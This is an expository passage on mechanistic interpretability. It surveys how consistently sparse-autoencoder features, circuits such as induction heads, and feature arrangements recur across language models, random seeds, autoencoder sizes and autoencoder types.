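If superposition spreads features over many neurons, comparing single neurons will miss much of what two models share. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two one-layer transformers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way.

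Two features can fire on the same tokens and still affect the output differently. In a one-layer model, each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token by an amount that researchers can calculate directly from the weights. For the two models' Arabic script features, the correlation was 0.91 between their activations but only 0.23 between their effects on the scores. In the most extreme case, two features fired almost identically on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS One, but their effects on the scores were negatively correlated.

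Bricken and colleagues explain that both "pone" features strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows the abbreviation in citations. Their effects on all other tokens look like noise and hardly matter, because those tokens were already implausible. When the group counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features with similar activations generally had similar effects. Most later comparisons lack this useful check.

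The features might also have come mostly from regularities in the text rather than from the model. To test this, the group shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained another autoencoder on the scrambled model. It found many features for single tokens but couldn't make sense of most of the rest. Training the language model therefore adds structure that the text alone doesn't supply.

Bricken and colleagues call a match between two models that differ only in their seed "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". As evidence of broader universality, they relied on resemblances to features in earlier work, such as detectors for German and for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Like the early reports of curve detectors, this evidence depends on a researcher recognizing the feature.

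### Similar arrangements of features

Two models could also arrange their features in a similar way without having exactly the same ones. To look for this, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models of different sizes and generations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one whose activations correlate with it most.
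2. They discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features have the same partner.
3. They list the remaining features' directions in two tables, with partners in the same row. A method called SVCCA reduces each table to its main dimensions, looks for the combinations of columns that correlate most between the tables, and averages those correlations. Rotating either model's space makes no difference to the score.
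4. They shuffle the pairs and calculate the score again.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The group also tested features for particular subjects, with these results for two other pairs of models:

| Subject | Pythia-70m and 160m: matched | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B: matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
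| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in the Gemma models, which rested on only 21 features.

The result applies to a selected minority of features, because the second step usually left about 20% of the pairs. Removing the others raised the scores considerably. Shuffled pairs are also an easy baseline to beat, since almost any sensible matching should do better. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195 for the two Gemma-2 models, although this was still far above its baseline. Both models in each pair used the same tokenizer, because the method compares activations token by token. There is good evidence that related models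 arrange some of their features in similar ways, but it doesn't show how much of the whole space they share.

### Circuits and algorithms that recur

The best-known recurring circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

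Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on sequences that weren't in the training data. Olsson and colleagues argue in the paper that induction heads play a major role in large models' general ability to learn from the text they are given.

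Researchers can test this by switching the heads off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did so in three models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn patterns in made-up token sequences. The two smaller models predicted tokens no better than chance when the outputs of all induction heads were set to zero. The largest still beat chance, but did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

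This is stronger evidence of a common function than a correlation between activations, but the kind of recurrence it supports is fairly abstract. Researchers identify induction heads by what they attend to, so heads in different models may differ in their exact weights and in what else they do. Olsson and colleagues admit that they had earlier used the term vaguely, for a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together.

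A small mathematical task shows how much can vary beneath a shared description. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on several tasks of this kind, including addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks can solve it by turning numbers into rotations. For inputs a and b, such a network scores each candidate answer c roughly by

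Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With the frequencies 16, 30 and 56, weighted equally, the right answer scores 3 and the number next to it about −0.5.

Four networks that differed in their random seed learned to do the task almost perfectly, but with different frequencies:

| Seed | Frequencies | Share of the variation in the output they explain |
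|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

The four networks use the same algorithm but have almost no features in common, and only 56 appears twice. No sparse autoencoder was involved, so the differences lie in the networks themselves.

The task may exaggerate how much language models vary. Because 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the data don't favour 16 over 43. Language is much less symmetrical. Common words and constructions matter more for prediction than rare ones, which probably leads models to learn some of the same features. But where several solutions are equally good, the argument from image networks doesn't imply that two models will learn the same one.

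### Two autoencoders for one model

Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and changed only the random starting weights of the autoencoder. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders twice, once by the weights that detect each feature and once by the directions that the features add to the reconstruction. Each time, they used the Hungarian algorithm to give every feature its own partner in the other autoencoder while making the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. The figure was 30% for two autoencoders with 131,000 features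 each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

Some features seem to turn up in nearly every autoencoder, while others seem to come from an enormous number of alternatives. A feature found in one autoencoder had about a 42% chance of appearing in a second, yet when Paulo and Belrose trained nine, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Simple random sampling from a fixed list of real features can't explain both figures. If each autoencoder picked 420 features at random from a list of 1,000, a feature in one would have a 42% chance of being in a second, but only about a 1% chance (0.58⁸) of being in none of the other eight.

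Many features without a partner were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activations well. Its nearest match in the second autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a clear meaning may still not appear in another run.

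### Features that split and combine

Changing the size of the autoencoder also changes which features it finds. An autoencoder with 512 features, trained on activations from one of Bricken and colleagues' small transformers, had one feature for base64 text. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three: one responded mainly to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

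Feature splitting alone is compatible with a fixed list of features that a large enough autoencoder would eventually reveal, and Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such an idealized list exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features.

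They moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the layer's activations. Some features reduced the error because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder. Other features increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already had similar ones, so the same information was counted twice. They could instead swap these features in for their counterparts.

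Some of the swapped features resembled several features in the smaller autoencoder at once, which simple splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small autoencoder could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, so only one would be active. Training for sparsity favours the nine combinations, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

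To see whether real features are combinations like these, the group trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their larger autoencoders. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from features including those for scientists, famous people, German things, and words beginning with a capital E. The second autoencoder's features were similar to those of an autoencoder with 3,072 features trained directly on GPT-2.

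The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the features' directions. A direction that divides neatly into parts may still be one that the model uses as a whole. For example, GPT-2 might need to treat Einstein as an individual to complete a sentence about him. The experiment does show that larger autoencoders don't reliably reveal more basic units, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

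### How the threshold changes the answer

When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found 42% with the same threshold. Their matching rule was stricter, but they report that taking each feature's nearest neighbour would have given almost the same share. The type of autoencoder probably matters more. Leask and colleagues used the older kind, with a ReLU and a penalty on activity, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

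Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the types on one layer of GPT-2, always with 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.7. JumpReLU, the third type covered here, sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a cutoff learned for that feature.

| Type | Active features per token | Variation in the layer explained | Features that recur in at least 95% of runs | Features that recur in at most 5% |
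|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type also reconstructs the layer least accurately, so choosing an autoencoder for its stability has a cost.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 small's residual stream, two random directions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. The two directions are still far from identical, since only 49% of one's squared length lies along the other. Suppose that five features have best matches of 0.97, 0.85, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.30. Four of them count as shared at a threshold of 0.6, three at 0.7 and one at 0.9. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold for several types of autoencoder, the stable share fell and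 the unstable share rose, but the types stayed in the same order.

Leask and colleagues chose their threshold by adding features to the smaller autoencoder and checking whether it improved. For GPT-2, features with a best match below 0.7 tended to improve it, and those above 0.7 tended to make it worse. For Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was 0.4. A feature with a best match of 0.5 would therefore count as new in GPT-2 but as a duplicate in Gemma 2 2B, so a single cutoff would not suit both models.

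How stable features appear also depends on how many runs they have to reappear in. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, with 96 TopK autoencoders, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. All three figures are fair summaries, but quoting only one could make the features sound much more or much less stable than they are.

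### Separating the autoencoder from the model

When researchers train a separate autoencoder on each of two language models, any mismatch between the features may come from the models or from the autoencoders. Both sources affect the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues reported. If two autoencoders trained on the same model learn mostly different features, two autoencoders trained on identical models presumably would too. A low match between models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless researchers also report how well features match between two autoencoders trained on one model.

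Shared starting weights can also make features seem more stable than they are. Researchers had some success matching features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders involved had all started from the same random seed, which probably explains part of that success. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent advantage of archetypal autoencoders, a type designed to be more stable, to shared starting weights. It also traces some of the instability to the usual training method, which lets an autoencoder's detecting weights and its output directions develop independently. Aligning the two made features more similar across seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, without changing the network under study.

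As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, so the trained model's stable features aren't something that autoencoders produce from any transformer. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, and someone reading them might not have noticed that the model was untrained.

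The stable features also matter more to the trained GPT-2. The researchers removed random sets of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction and let the model continue from what was left. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones still harmed the model's predictions much more. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

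The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so the unstable features aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders divide a common region in different ways. Similarly, the circle of orientations covered by InceptionV1's ten curve detectors was more stable than the boundaries between them.

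An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers invented 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. They recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well. The explanation is less clear-cut for GPT-2, whose unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, a large region for separate runs to share. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

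*PhysSAE* (2026) also found, outside language, that properties of a network can be reproducible even when the individual features used to measure them are not. It studied networks trained to solve physical equations. Autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same network found quite different directions, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched directions. But the measured localization of the network's causally important features was stable, even across separately trained networks.

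One way to avoid the matching problem is to train a single dictionary on several models, as Thasarathan and colleagues did with image networks. A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind, with one list of features but a separate direction for each feature in each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare a language model at different stages of its training. A feature is present at two stages if its direction is long at both, and is mainly specific to one stage if its direction is long there and close to zero at the other.

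*SharedSAE* (2026) applies the idea of a common dictionary to different language models, and can also fit another model to a completed dictionary. As with image networks, joint training rewards agreement, so the common entries are partly a result of the method. *SharedSAE* treats convergence on the same features as background, and claims only that a shared dictionary "can be learned for the evaluated model roster".
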